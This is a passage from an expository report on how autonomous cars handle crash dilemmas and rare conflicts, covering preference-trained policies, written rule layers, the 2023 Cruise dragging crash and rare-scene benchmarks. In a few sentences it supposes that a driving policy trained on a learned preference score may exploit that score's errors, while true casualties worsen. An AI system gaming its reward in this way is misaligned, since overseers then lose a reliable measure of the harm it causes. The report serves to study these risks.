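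The researchers interpret the result as the policy faithfully learning the raters' preference for inaction or self-sacrifice over steering harm towards a smaller group. Their evidence for this is weak. The 42.5% figure measures the policy's agreement with the casualty-minimising labels, not with the raters. The policy also swerved right in some of the 200 scenarios but never left, whereas a reluctance to steer into people should apply to both sides. During training, the preference model's score levelled off while the true casualty measure kept getting worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to noise in the ratings. That noise could explain much of the result without any shared moral preference.

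The policy had only two raters, so even if it had copied them perfectly, it would not have shown what people in general prefer. With two raters, it is also impossible to tell which choices reflected a common intuition and which were personal quirks. The researchers make the same point and do not claim that the preferences generalise.

Another limitation is that each scenario starts when a collision is already unavoidable and ends after a single choice, so the experiment cannot test earlier decisions that might have prevented the crash. The researchers also blocked the policy from braking, so it could not learn how much a slower impact matters.

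### Whether opinions can settle what a car should do

Casualty-minimising labels are at least based on an explicit moral theory, unlike survey answers. Travis LaCroix argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that researchers misuse dilemmas when they treat such answers as a benchmark, which is a dataset with a measure of performance. An image-recognition benchmark can measure how often a program labels photographs of dogs correctly, because there is a fact about whether a photograph shows a dog. If the Moral Machine is the benchmark, a program scores well when it agrees with most respondents, so researchers who use it this way are treating the majority's answers as moral facts.

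LaCroix calls this a category mistake. Philosophers construct dilemmas to have no clear solution, then vary the details to see when people's intuitions change. Such a case supports only the conclusion that if people have certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them. It cannot show that an action is right. Philosophers have not established that utilitarianism is correct. If they had, engineers could use dilemmas to check whether a car followed it.

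A moral anti-realist, who denies that there are moral facts, might reply that public acceptance is then the best available standard. LaCroix grants this but considers it beside the point. He objects that researchers present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics, and that companies could then advertise a car as ethical because its choices match survey results. This objection is decisive against calling the car ethical, but it has less force against a company that claims only to have built a car whose priorities most people accept.

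Such a company still needs a reason to follow public opinion. Awad and colleagues offer a practical one, that citizens who reject the principles behind the cars will not buy them or tolerate them on the road. This is a reason to find out what people think, and perhaps to explain an unpopular choice carefully, but not always to do as they say. Noothigattu and colleagues cite another reason, that a combined judgement may be morally better than any individual's because personal mistakes cancel out. But mistakes that most people share, which may include a prejudice against homeless people, do not cancel out.

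That prejudice also puts survey results in conflict with human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in that protection, including by sex and social origin. A car that spared executives instead of homeless people would be hard to reconcile with either provision. Awad and colleagues note that even the popular preference for sparing children conflicts with a German ethics commission's ban on weighing personal characteristics.

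Developers could respond by deleting sex, status and age from the model. This is easy when the input is a list of 23 numbers, but harder with a network that works from camera images and may detect a person's clothes or build. Deleting these traits also changes the justification for the system, because a developer who discards the answers that violate people's rights relies on a theory of rights to decide which opinions count. The developer would have to defend that theory on other grounds.

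The survey may have produced some of the troubling answers. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the survey's trolley-style questions had produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. The philosopher Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, explains how this could happen. Respondents who have to choose between a large woman and a fit man will use body size if they know nothing else about them.

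Jaques's main objection, which would also apply to a better survey, is that an acceptable answer about one crash may make a terrible rule. "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," she writes. Someone might reasonably choose to save a baby over an elderly person. But if every car followed that rule, she argues, supermarket car parks would become so dangerous for old people that they could no longer go shopping. Similarly, if cars spared lawful pedestrians at the expense of jaywalkers, the penalty for jaywalking would in effect be death.

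If the rule applies only when a crash is unavoidable, as Noothigattu and colleagues intend, it would seldom affect old people, and the car park example is exaggerated. The example is less exaggerated if developers use the survey to train the whole policy, because a lower penalty for hitting old people could also make the car leave them less room on an ordinary street. In either case, respondents were judging a single crash, and nobody asked them about the rule.

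### Conflicts that nobody was asked about

A preference model gives an answer for any conflict that engineers can describe in its inputs, however strange. A weighted-sum model ignores anything missing from its list of features. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that theirs contains no probabilities or degrees of harm. Moral Machine respondents knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, and Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic.

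This matters even in the familiar dilemma. A child hit at 26 km/h may well survive, while a cyclist hit at 50 km/h is in much greater danger. The model would record only that one option kills a child and the other an adult. Because respondents strongly favoured children, it would probably steer the car into the cyclist.

Engineers could account for probabilities by counting expected deaths. Five people with a 10% risk each would count as 0.5 of a death, and one person with a 40% risk as 0.4, so the car would endanger the one person. People might accept this, or they might object to exposing anyone to such a high risk. The survey doesn't show which, because respondents only judged cases where the deaths were certain. They also never judged groups of more than five. For a bus with 40 passengers, a weighted sum multiplies one passenger's weight by 40, whether or not people think that way.

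The model can give the same output when it lacks relevant information as when people disagree. Suppose the car must choose between hitting a lorry full of petrol and an identical lorry full of sand, and the model's features do not include cargo. The two options get equal scores, so the model predicts that people would split evenly, as it would for a dilemma that really had divided thousands of respondents. Developers could train several models on different samples of answers and have the car brake hard when their predictions differ. That would catch some unfamiliar conflicts, but models that all lack the same relevant feature will make the same wrong prediction.

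A neural-network preference model can score camera footage without a fixed list of features, but it extrapolates when it scores unfamiliar scenes, just as a learned policy does when it acts in them. If developers use those scores as the reward, the policy may also learn to exploit their errors. In a novel conflict, the preference model can then misjudge an outcome, and the policy can also misjudge which action leads to it.

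Asking raters about longer stretches of driving would avoid some of these problems. The Bradley-Terry formula also works for whole clips if the model adds up the scores of the actions in each. Raters could compare a car that slows when a ball rolls into the road with one that keeps its speed, a choice they know from their own driving. Such comparisons might also supply the reward for giving way that Sisask and colleagues could not write as a formula. They would not settle whom the car should put at risk when slowing down is not enough.

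## Putting written rules around a learned policy

Developers who have an answer to that question can write it as a rule and keep it outside the learned policy. Training the answer into the policy's weights may change how the car drives in other situations, whereas a rule layer applies it only when the rule's conditions are met. The layer can reject a path the policy proposes, rank several proposed paths, or replace the policy's command with its own.

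Together, the recent systems described earlier use all three methods. Waymo's validation layer, which may be partly learned, vetoes trajectories; RiSE-Drive's formula ranks them; and NVIDIA's rule-based emergency braking can replace the policy's command.

A veto works only if an acceptable path remains, and ranking works only if at least one of the proposals is good. Replacement has neither limitation, but it can undo a good decision, such as braking gently to spare the van. The policy must then resume driving from a position it would not have reached on its own and may not have been trained for.

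### Safe following distances

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its rules are meant to ensure that an autonomous car never causes a crash, though other drivers may still crash into it. The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

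*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the car's speed and *w* is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the vehicle ahead covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

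Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The car responds in half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 7. The car covers 7.2 metres before it brakes and 27.7 metres while braking, and the vehicle ahead covers 13.8 metres. The required distance is 7.2 + 27.7 − 13.8 = 21.1 metres. If the gap is smaller, a rule layer can make the car brake, whatever the learned policy outputs.

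Someone has to choose these numbers, and the choice affects how much danger the car can cope with. If developers assume that their car always brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more, the required distance falls to 11.9 metres. Suppose the vehicle ahead runs into a stationary lorry and stops dead, which the formula rules out. A car that follows at 21.1 metres, responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared will just stop in time. At 11.9 metres, it hits the wreck at about 40 km/h. The shorter distance lets more cars use the road, so developers who choose it improve everyday mobility by giving up some safety in rare conflicts.

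RSS is mainly about fault. In the street scene, the van is 8 metres behind the car. If the van's driver takes a second to respond and the other figures stay the same, the van should be 32.7 metres behind, so its driver is to blame if it hits the car. The distance rule does not determine how hard the car should try to protect a careless driver. RSS also includes a more general rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. This rule favours gentle braking when the child is 25 metres ahead, but it does not resolve a dilemma, where avoiding one crash means causing another.

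### Ranked rulebooks

Developers can decide in advance which rule takes priority when rules conflict. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a path violates it, and developers rank the rules by importance. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

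Suppose the rules, from most to least important, are to avoid hitting people, avoid hitting vehicles, stay in lane and keep the ride comfortable. In the street scene, full braking and gentle braking both avoid the child, so they tie on the first rule. Full braking leads to a collision with the van, so gentle braking is better on the second. With the child 10 metres ahead, every path violates the first rule, and the result depends on how that rule measures a violation. If it uses impact speed, hitting the child at 26 km/h is a smaller violation than hitting the cyclist at 50 km/h. If it only counts the people hit, the two paths tie and the choice depends on the lower rules, so the car might choose whom to hit based on lane markings.

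The developers may also leave some rules unranked because they cannot agree on a ranking or because none seems justified. This is more candid than making up a number, but two paths may then be incomparable, and the car still needs some other way to choose between them.

Strict ranking also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain, because it treats hitting a person as infinitely worse than hitting a vehicle. The car would brake fully and risk a collision with the van even if gentle braking left only a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the child. Strict ranking would also keep the car parked, as an infinite collision penalty in a reward function would. Developers can avoid this by ignoring risks below some threshold, but in choosing the threshold they again decide how much safety to trade for mobility.

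### The Munich planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) describes a planner that makes its trade-offs explicit. The planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, scores each possible trajectory by the risk it imposes on each person. The researchers believed it was the first ethical trajectory planner that both followed a European Commission expert group's recommendations and applied to traffic in general.

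The planner first generates many trajectories. For each one, it estimates everybody's risk, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm represents the probability of a serious injury, and is calculated with a formula fitted to American crash records. It depends on the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, sex and damage to property.

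The planner then sorts the trajectories into levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if nothing better is available. For instance, the car stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them is too risky. Among valid trajectories, it picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and mobility. If there is no valid trajectory, it considers only risk, using this formula:

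risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)^*γ* − *w*₁ × responsibility

Each term represents an ethical principle. The first, called the Bayes principle, keeps total risk low. The second favours equal treatment. The third protects whoever could be hurt worst, however unlikely that is. The fourth gives less weight to the risk of people responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. Drivers also carry a little responsibility simply for using a heavy, fast vehicle. The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk.

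An example with invented risks shows how the principles conflict. A car with one passenger can either pass close to a cyclist or move into the oncoming lane.

| | Close to the cyclist | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Average risk | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Difference in risk | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Greatest harm | 0.5 | 0.9 |

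The car stays close to the cyclist if only the average counts. If the difference counts equally, the car enters the oncoming lane, which has a cost of 0.019 instead of 0.044. If the greatest harm also counts equally, with *γ* at 1, the car passes close to the cyclist again, at a cost of 0.544 instead of 0.919. Even with equal weights, the greatest harm dominates because the formula does not multiply it by a probability. Raising *γ* to 50 would shrink it enough for the car to choose the oncoming lane again.

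The equality term can also make the car raise one person's risk without making anyone safer. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 0.02 and the passenger's is zero. Raising the passenger's risk to 0.02 increases the average from 0.01 to 0.02 but reduces the difference from 0.02 to zero. With equal weights, the combined penalty from these two terms falls from 0.03 to 0.02. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Developers could avoid the problem here by giving equality less than half the weight of the average.

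The responsibility term needs similar care. Geisslinger and colleagues want the car never to be rewarded for needlessly endangering a responsible person. But their printed formula averages the risks in the first term and sums them in the responsibility term. With two people present, each person's risk counts half in the average, so for anyone with a responsibility above 0.5, the formula subtracts more for their risk than it adds. This may just be a notation error, but a small error like this in a written rule can reverse the rule's purpose.

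The researchers compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. The principles in the cost function had equal weights, except for responsibility, which the researchers left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

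Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. The simulated accidents only partly supported this result, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under both planners. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The experiment shows that the cost function can shift estimated risk as intended, but not that it protects pedestrians and cyclists when crashes happen.

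Geisslinger and colleagues did not choose final weights or a maximum acceptable risk, which they think society should agree on. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) aims to improve their model, partly by better predicting where road users will go. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates trajectories by how well they fit human reasons. The Munich cost function does not depend on how the trajectories are generated, so it could also rank those proposed by a learned policy.

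### Learning within written limits

The three-stage proposal in Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, introduced earlier, gives written rules priority from the start. In the first stage, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists agree on public rules, for example that injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable people come first. If no rule applies, the rules conflict, or the right action is unclear, the car brakes and evades. The second stage adds learning, but only for what the rules leave open. In the third, the system explains its decisions in ordinary language so that people can find and correct mistakes.

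Goodall wanted visible limits because manufacturers have an incentive to favour their own passengers, and a preference hidden in a neural network might show up only in long-term crash statistics. A public rule against favouring passengers would give outsiders a standard to check the car against. But the second stage is only as safe as the boundary between the rules and the learned part. The learned part handles the cases that the rule-writers did not foresee, where they had the least idea what limits to set.

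The engineer Nelson de Moura and his colleagues instead have people choose the form of the ethical rule and use data to help set its numbers. In an earlier version of their planner, every collision carried the same penalty. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) multiplies that penalty by a weight based on each road user's "valence", which is how strong a claim to safety society gives that person. A valence may reflect how vulnerable someone is, for instance.

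They propose fitting the ethical weights first, using specially selected dilemmas, and then fitting the settings for ordinary driving to recorded data. The second stage must stay within the ethical constraints so that improving ordinary driving does not undo them. People set the valences themselves and would also have to decide the right outcome of each dilemma. The chapter reports no fitted weights, so it is not known how well they would carry over to other dilemmas.

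If every action leads to a collision, the car ignores progress and compares expected harms. Suppose one action gives two people expected harms of 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0.3 each. Under a utilitarian rule, the car chooses the first action, because the total harm is 0.5 instead of 0.6. Under a rule based on John Rawls's theory of justice, it chooses the second if 0.3 is below a danger threshold, because the worst-off person faces 0.3 instead of 0.5. If the first person's valence gives their harm double weight, the utilitarian totals become 1.0 and 0.9, and the car chooses the second action under that rule too.

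The Rawlsian version adds two restrictions. The car must keep to the traffic code, and it must not endanger people who had no part in creating the conflict, so it may not swerve onto the pavement to escape. These are discrete programming choices, and developers can explain them without mentioning weights. But like a separate crash module, they work only if the car recognises the dilemma.

### How rules fail in novel conflicts

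A clearly written rule can still depend on a learned guess. Suppose a rule requires full braking for pedestrians but allows the car to drive over light debris when a vehicle is close behind. A child in a cardboard-box costume runs into the road, and the perception network gives a 70% probability that the object is a box and 30% that it is a person. If the car applies the rule to the most likely label, it drives on. Without changing the rule's wording, the developers could have the car brake whenever the probability of a person exceeds 10%. It would then brake for the child, but also for some real boxes.

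Such errors are especially likely in a novel conflict, and the rule layer is prone to them too if its inputs come from a network trained on the same recordings as the policy. Developers can give the layer its own sensors or simpler tests, such as checking whether anything solid is in the way. A car using that test would brake for the child in the box without identifying the child, but it would also brake for an empty box.

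Rules that work well separately can also clash. A rule against entering the oncoming lane and a rule to make way for ambulances may never conflict in testing, but may conflict on a street narrowed by a fallen tree. The developers can rank the two rules, but only if they think of the combination, and 30 rules produce 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A general ranking covers every combination, but for some of them the developers would have wanted a different order.

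When the rules give no answer, developers rely on a fallback. Goodall suggested braking and evading, and many driving systems aim for what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop out of the way of traffic. The name is misleading, because a car that stops on a railway crossing or in the path of a fire has not minimised its risk. Pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane, but it requires the car to move, which is safe only if the car has correctly detected what is around and underneath it.

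### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A crash in San Francisco involved both a wrong input and an unsuitable fallback. Cruise (2024), the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate and released its technical report. Parts of the report, including much of the account of planning, are blacked out, but the sequence of events is clear.

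An empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The robotaxi had identified her correctly and tracked her throughout. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either of them would block its own path.

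The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and carried her forward on its bonnet and roof. Within a second, the robotaxi's tracking of her became intermittent. She fell into the robotaxi's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had ordered braking at that moment. It ordered braking only 0.25 seconds before impact, after detecting something in front of it, and hit her at 30 km/h. Its left front wheel ran over her.

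The car's collision system then detected the impact and looked up the tracked object's position just beforehand. But the woman was so low and close that the lidar sensors could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system inferred that she had been beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact.

Cruise's collision protocol required an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind. After a side impact, which it rated as less severe, it required the car to stop in the outermost lane. The car followed the side-impact rule. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about six metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped because her body resisted the movement and one wheel turned differently from the others, which the car treated as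 a fault.

The protocol treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so the failure did not depend on whether the car recognised her as a person. The engineers had allowed for the system misclassifying a person, but not for it misjudging where the person was. The car's wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

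### Two lessons from the crash

Written rules generalise badly too. Cruise's protocol relied on a link between the side of the car that was hit and the severity of the collision, which may hold in most crashes but did not hold in this one. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian in such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". When the case arose, the protocol applied a response designed for other collisions, much as a learned policy might have done.

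One could also draw the opposite lesson, that better rules and detection would have been enough. Exponent found that the root cause of the dragging was the car's mistaken classification of the collision as a side impact, and that the map error contributed. If the car had located the woman correctly, it would have made an emergency stop under its existing protocol. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025), a closing summary by the American road-safety regulator, quotes Cruise's statement that with updated software the car "would have remained stationary". The summary reports no independent test of that claim, and Cruise had stopped operating by then.

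The second lesson is convincing for this crash, but engineers can nearly always write a rule for a crash they have already seen. Showing that better rules would have been enough more generally would require a rule that Cruise could reasonably have written beforehand and that would also work in crashes nobody had described.

Koopman suggests a rule that comes close. After a collision, the car should wait briefly for remote staff, and it should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. A car can follow this rule without detecting which side was hit or whether its map is right. Cruise's system already treated the unknown object as something that might be a person, so it had enough information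 to apply the rule. Remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had begun to move after less than two.

The crash also gives little reason to prefer learned behaviour to written rules. The robotaxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was still crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A rule layer that enforced slowing down would have overridden the prediction and given the robotaxi more time to react when she was thrown back into its path.

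Simple, cautious rules are therefore easier to justify than either more detailed protocols or no rules at all. However, a car that waits after every suspected contact with a person will sometimes block an ambulance after a false alarm, such as hitting a plastic bag. Cruise's cars had already drawn criticism for stopping in the street and blocking traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman thinks this pressure may have encouraged the design that moved the car so quickly. Developers can shorten the wait by employing more remote staff, but they still have to decide how long a car may block a street while someone checks under it.

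## Testing behaviour in conflicts the training data lacked

Cruise learned how its cars treated a person trapped underneath when it happened on a public street. Developers would rather learn such things in a test, but somebody has to imagine or record a conflict before anyone can test a car in it, and by then it is no longer wholly unforeseen. They can instead test a policy on conflicts missing from its training data, and use the results to estimate how it would handle conflicts that nobody has thought of.

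### Why road miles do not suffice

Testers could also drive and wait for conflicts to occur. Suppose a car meets one type of conflict, such as a child in a cardboard-box costume, once every 10 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 300 × 10 million = 3 billion miles to observe 300 encounters. If it handled all 300 safely, the test would only rule out failure rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A car that fails in 1% of encounters would still have about a 5% chance of producing the same record, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

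Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). A conflict that occurs once every 10 million miles would have come up about 17 times over that distance.

| Miles driven | Encounters | Failure rate still possible after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 17 | 16% |
| 3 billion | 300 | 1% |
| 30 billion | 3,000 | 0.1% |

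If a type of conflict occurs once every 10 million miles and the car fails in 1% of those cases, it fails in that type of conflict once every billion miles. But the long tail contains many such types. If there are 1,000, equally rare and handled equally well, the car fails once every million miles.

Road miles are a much better measure of ordinary crashes, which happen often enough to count, than of rare conflicts. Retraining makes the rare conflicts even harder to measure, because miles driven under the old policy are evidence about the new one only if the two behave alike.

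### Withholding whole types of conflict

Developers usually test a policy on a random sample of recordings held out of training, which tells them little about how it handles novel conflicts. Suppose they have 1,000 clips of cargo falling from lorries, train on 900 and test on the other 100. A good result shows that the policy can handle falling cargo after seeing 900 examples. To find out what it would do if it had seen none, they have to withhold all 1,000, and probably also the clips of ladders falling from vans. Zheng and colleagues ran this kind of test by removing highway-speed swerves around obstacles from their training data.

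Developers can repeat the test, withholding a different type of conflict each time. If the policy handles 18 out of 20 withheld types almost as well as if it had trained on them, but fails badly on the other two, they have a rough idea of how often extrapolation fails. The estimate is rough because all 20 are types that somebody could name, and because the released policy, unlike those tested, will have trained on all of them.

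A type of conflict withheld from training stops being a fair test once developers adjust the policy to do better on it. Organisers of public benchmarks try to prevent this. Waymo, for example, hides the test answers for its benchmark of rare scenes and allows only six submissions every 30 days.

The test should also be closed-loop, with the car's actions affecting the situations it faces next, since small errors can then compound. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner that scored 90.5 on NAVSIM, not far below human drivers, but the surrounding traffic in that test does not react to the car. The same planner completed only 31% of the 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. The two tests use different scenes, and Bench2Drive uses artificial images, so compounding errors explain only some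 of the difference.

In 2024, Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues published interPlan, an early closed-loop benchmark for rare situations. They modified recorded scenes to include hazards such as roadworks, crash sites and jaywalking pedestrians. Neither rule-based nor learned planners could get through these scenes safely. A hybrid performed best, with a language model choosing the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carrying it out.

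### Comparing the car with an attentive human driver

A failure rate is hard to judge on its own, because in some conflicts no driver could avoid a collision. Testers can therefore put a model of a human driver into the same simulated conflict for comparison. In the street scene, if the child is 25 metres ahead, a driver who takes a second to react hits the child, while an automated car can stop in time. If the child is 10 metres ahead, both hit the child, the car at 26 km/h and the driver at 50 km/h, a difference that counting collisions alone would miss.

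In 2022, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison of the company's software with a reference driver called NIEON, which is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The software has changed a great deal since then, and the company chose both the crashes and the reference driver.

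Waymo's more recent headline figures use an easier standard. Tsui's presentation compares the company's cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The cars had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes in each of three categories: crashes that set off an airbag, injured someone, or caused serious injury or death. Data from real roads has an advantage over simulation. But the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car could beat it and still do worse than an attentive driver in a particular kind of conflict.

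A comparison of totals can hide such cases even when the reference driver is attentive. Suppose the reference driver collides in 30 of 300 simulated conflicts and the car collides in 20. If the reference driver avoids eight of the car's 20, the car prevents 18 collisions and causes eight new ones. Testers should report those eight separately, because the people hurt in them would have been safe with a careful human at the wheel.

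Human reference models also become less reliable as conflicts become stranger. Researchers use data from past conflicts to estimate how quickly people react. Few drivers have met a burning vehicle in their lane, so the reference model has to extrapolate, as the learned policy does.

### Waymo's benchmark of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's end-to-end dataset, which contains 4,021 20-second clips of unusual driving. The clips include a flock of birds in the road, a falling scooter and cyclists losing control. To show how rare such scenes are, the researchers ran their selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

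Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three miles containing scenes like those in the benchmark, so these scenes are much more common than a conflict that occurs once in 10 million miles. The scenes are sorted into 11 groups, such as construction, pedestrians and debris, and none of these groups is reserved for the test set. Some cities appear only in the test set. The benchmark therefore measures how a system handles rare scenes, some of them in new places, but not how it handles whole types of conflict withheld from the training set.

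Human raters decided what counts as good driving. For each clip, they found the moment when the car had to react. A Waymo model proposed up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and the raters chose three from a shortlist and scored them. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for being unsafe, breaking traffic law or reacting late, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults. On the basic scale, however, a dangerous manoeuvre loses the same number of points as an illegal one, and only twice as many as unnecessary braking.

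A system under test then plans its own path. If this stays close enough to one of the rated paths, it gets that path's full rating. Otherwise its score is

rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

where *d* is its distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. For example, a path that strays 1.3 times the permitted distance from one rated 10 scores 10 × 0.1^0.3, or about 5. At normal city speeds, the permitted distance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. After five seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. The system gets the best score that any of the three rated paths gives it, averaged over the two times, but never less than 4. This is the rater feedback score.

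The systems whose reports Xu and colleagues discussed in 2025 scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The best results have since improved slightly.

| System | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine (2025) | Language model that reasons before planning | 7.986 |
| DriveMA (2026) | Language model that states a checkable action | 8.079 |
| GGDriver (2026) | Imitation learning without a language model | 8.110 |
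| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning (2026) | Language model whose reasoning has a variable influence | 8.135 |

*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes 64 paths and then examines the parts of the camera images that each path runs through. It scored higher than every reasoning model it was compared with. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026), which does use a reasoning model, has the top score. The two scores are only 0.025 points apart on a scale from 4 to 10, so this benchmark does not settle whether reasoning in words helps in rare scenes.

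Systems do worse in harder scenes. The smaller version of the model in *DriveMA* (2026) scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on the "Spotlight" scenes, which were hand-picked for difficulty. Averages can also hide failures, since a system could average 8.1 by scoring 9 in 82% of scenes and the minimum of 4 in the other 18%.

Developers increasingly train on the score itself. Poutine used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, and GGDriver learned to rank its paths by predicting it. Doing so is legitimate, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the car would drive well in conflicts where nobody has rated any paths. Waymo is not running a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

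### Why closeness to a recorded path can mislead

The rater feedback score replaced a simpler measure, the average distance between the planned path and the one the recorded driver took. That measure treats a single drive as the only right answer. If the recorded driver passed a fallen ladder on the left and the system plans to pass it just as safely on the right, the plan counts as several metres wrong. Xu and colleagues compared the two measures for 19 submissions and found only a mild correlation.

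Raters solve part of this problem by approving more than one path, but their scores still depend on distance from an approved path. Suppose the approved response in the street scene is the gentle braking that spares both the child and the van. A system that brakes at 3.6 metres per second squared instead of 4.4 needs 27 metres to stop and hits the child at about 13 km/h. It still receives full marks, because its path is never more than five metres ahead of the approved one and stays within the permitted distance at both times.

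Sun and colleagues, who counted the dangers that planners add, also checked whether closeness goes with safety. They used 151 scenes from Waymo's benchmark and recognised 32 kinds of danger, drawn from California's driver handbook.

| Planner | Average distance from the human path over five seconds | Scenes with an added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

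The planner that stayed closest to the human path added dangers most often, so a ranking by distance can be the reverse of a ranking by safety. The distances differ by only 18 centimetres, which is too little to show that straying further is safer. For any one planner, larger deviations did tend to be more dangerous.

The rater feedback score did no better. Even among the paths with the highest scores, 40% added a danger. However, this result depends on what the annotators considered dangerous, and they were asked to include possible future risks. The three researchers who labelled the scenes agreed fairly well, but annotators from outside the project were less consistent.

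### Driving models that reason in words

A person who sees smoke ahead can work out that they should take another street, even if they have never seen a vehicle on fire. Several developers hope that a driving model will generalise in the same way if it writes a reasoning trace before it acts. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, using a dataset called KITScenes LongTail.

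The dataset contains 1,000 rare driving scenes, each nine seconds long, which the researchers recorded in south-west Germany over two years. The scenes include crashes, road closures, roadworks, snow, heavy rain, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They also include some ordinary junctions, to test whether models follow instructions. The researchers set aside 400 scenes for testing. In each one, a model receives camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and plans the next five seconds of driving.

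None of the models had been trained on this dataset, so its scenes were new to them, but their developers may well have trained them on other scenes of snow, roadworks and crashes.

Each scene comes with three reference paths, and the multi-manoeuvre score depends on which of them the planned path most resembles.

| What the planned path resembles | Score |
|---|---|
| The expert driver's path | 10 |
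| The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| None of the reference paths | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| A crash | 0 |

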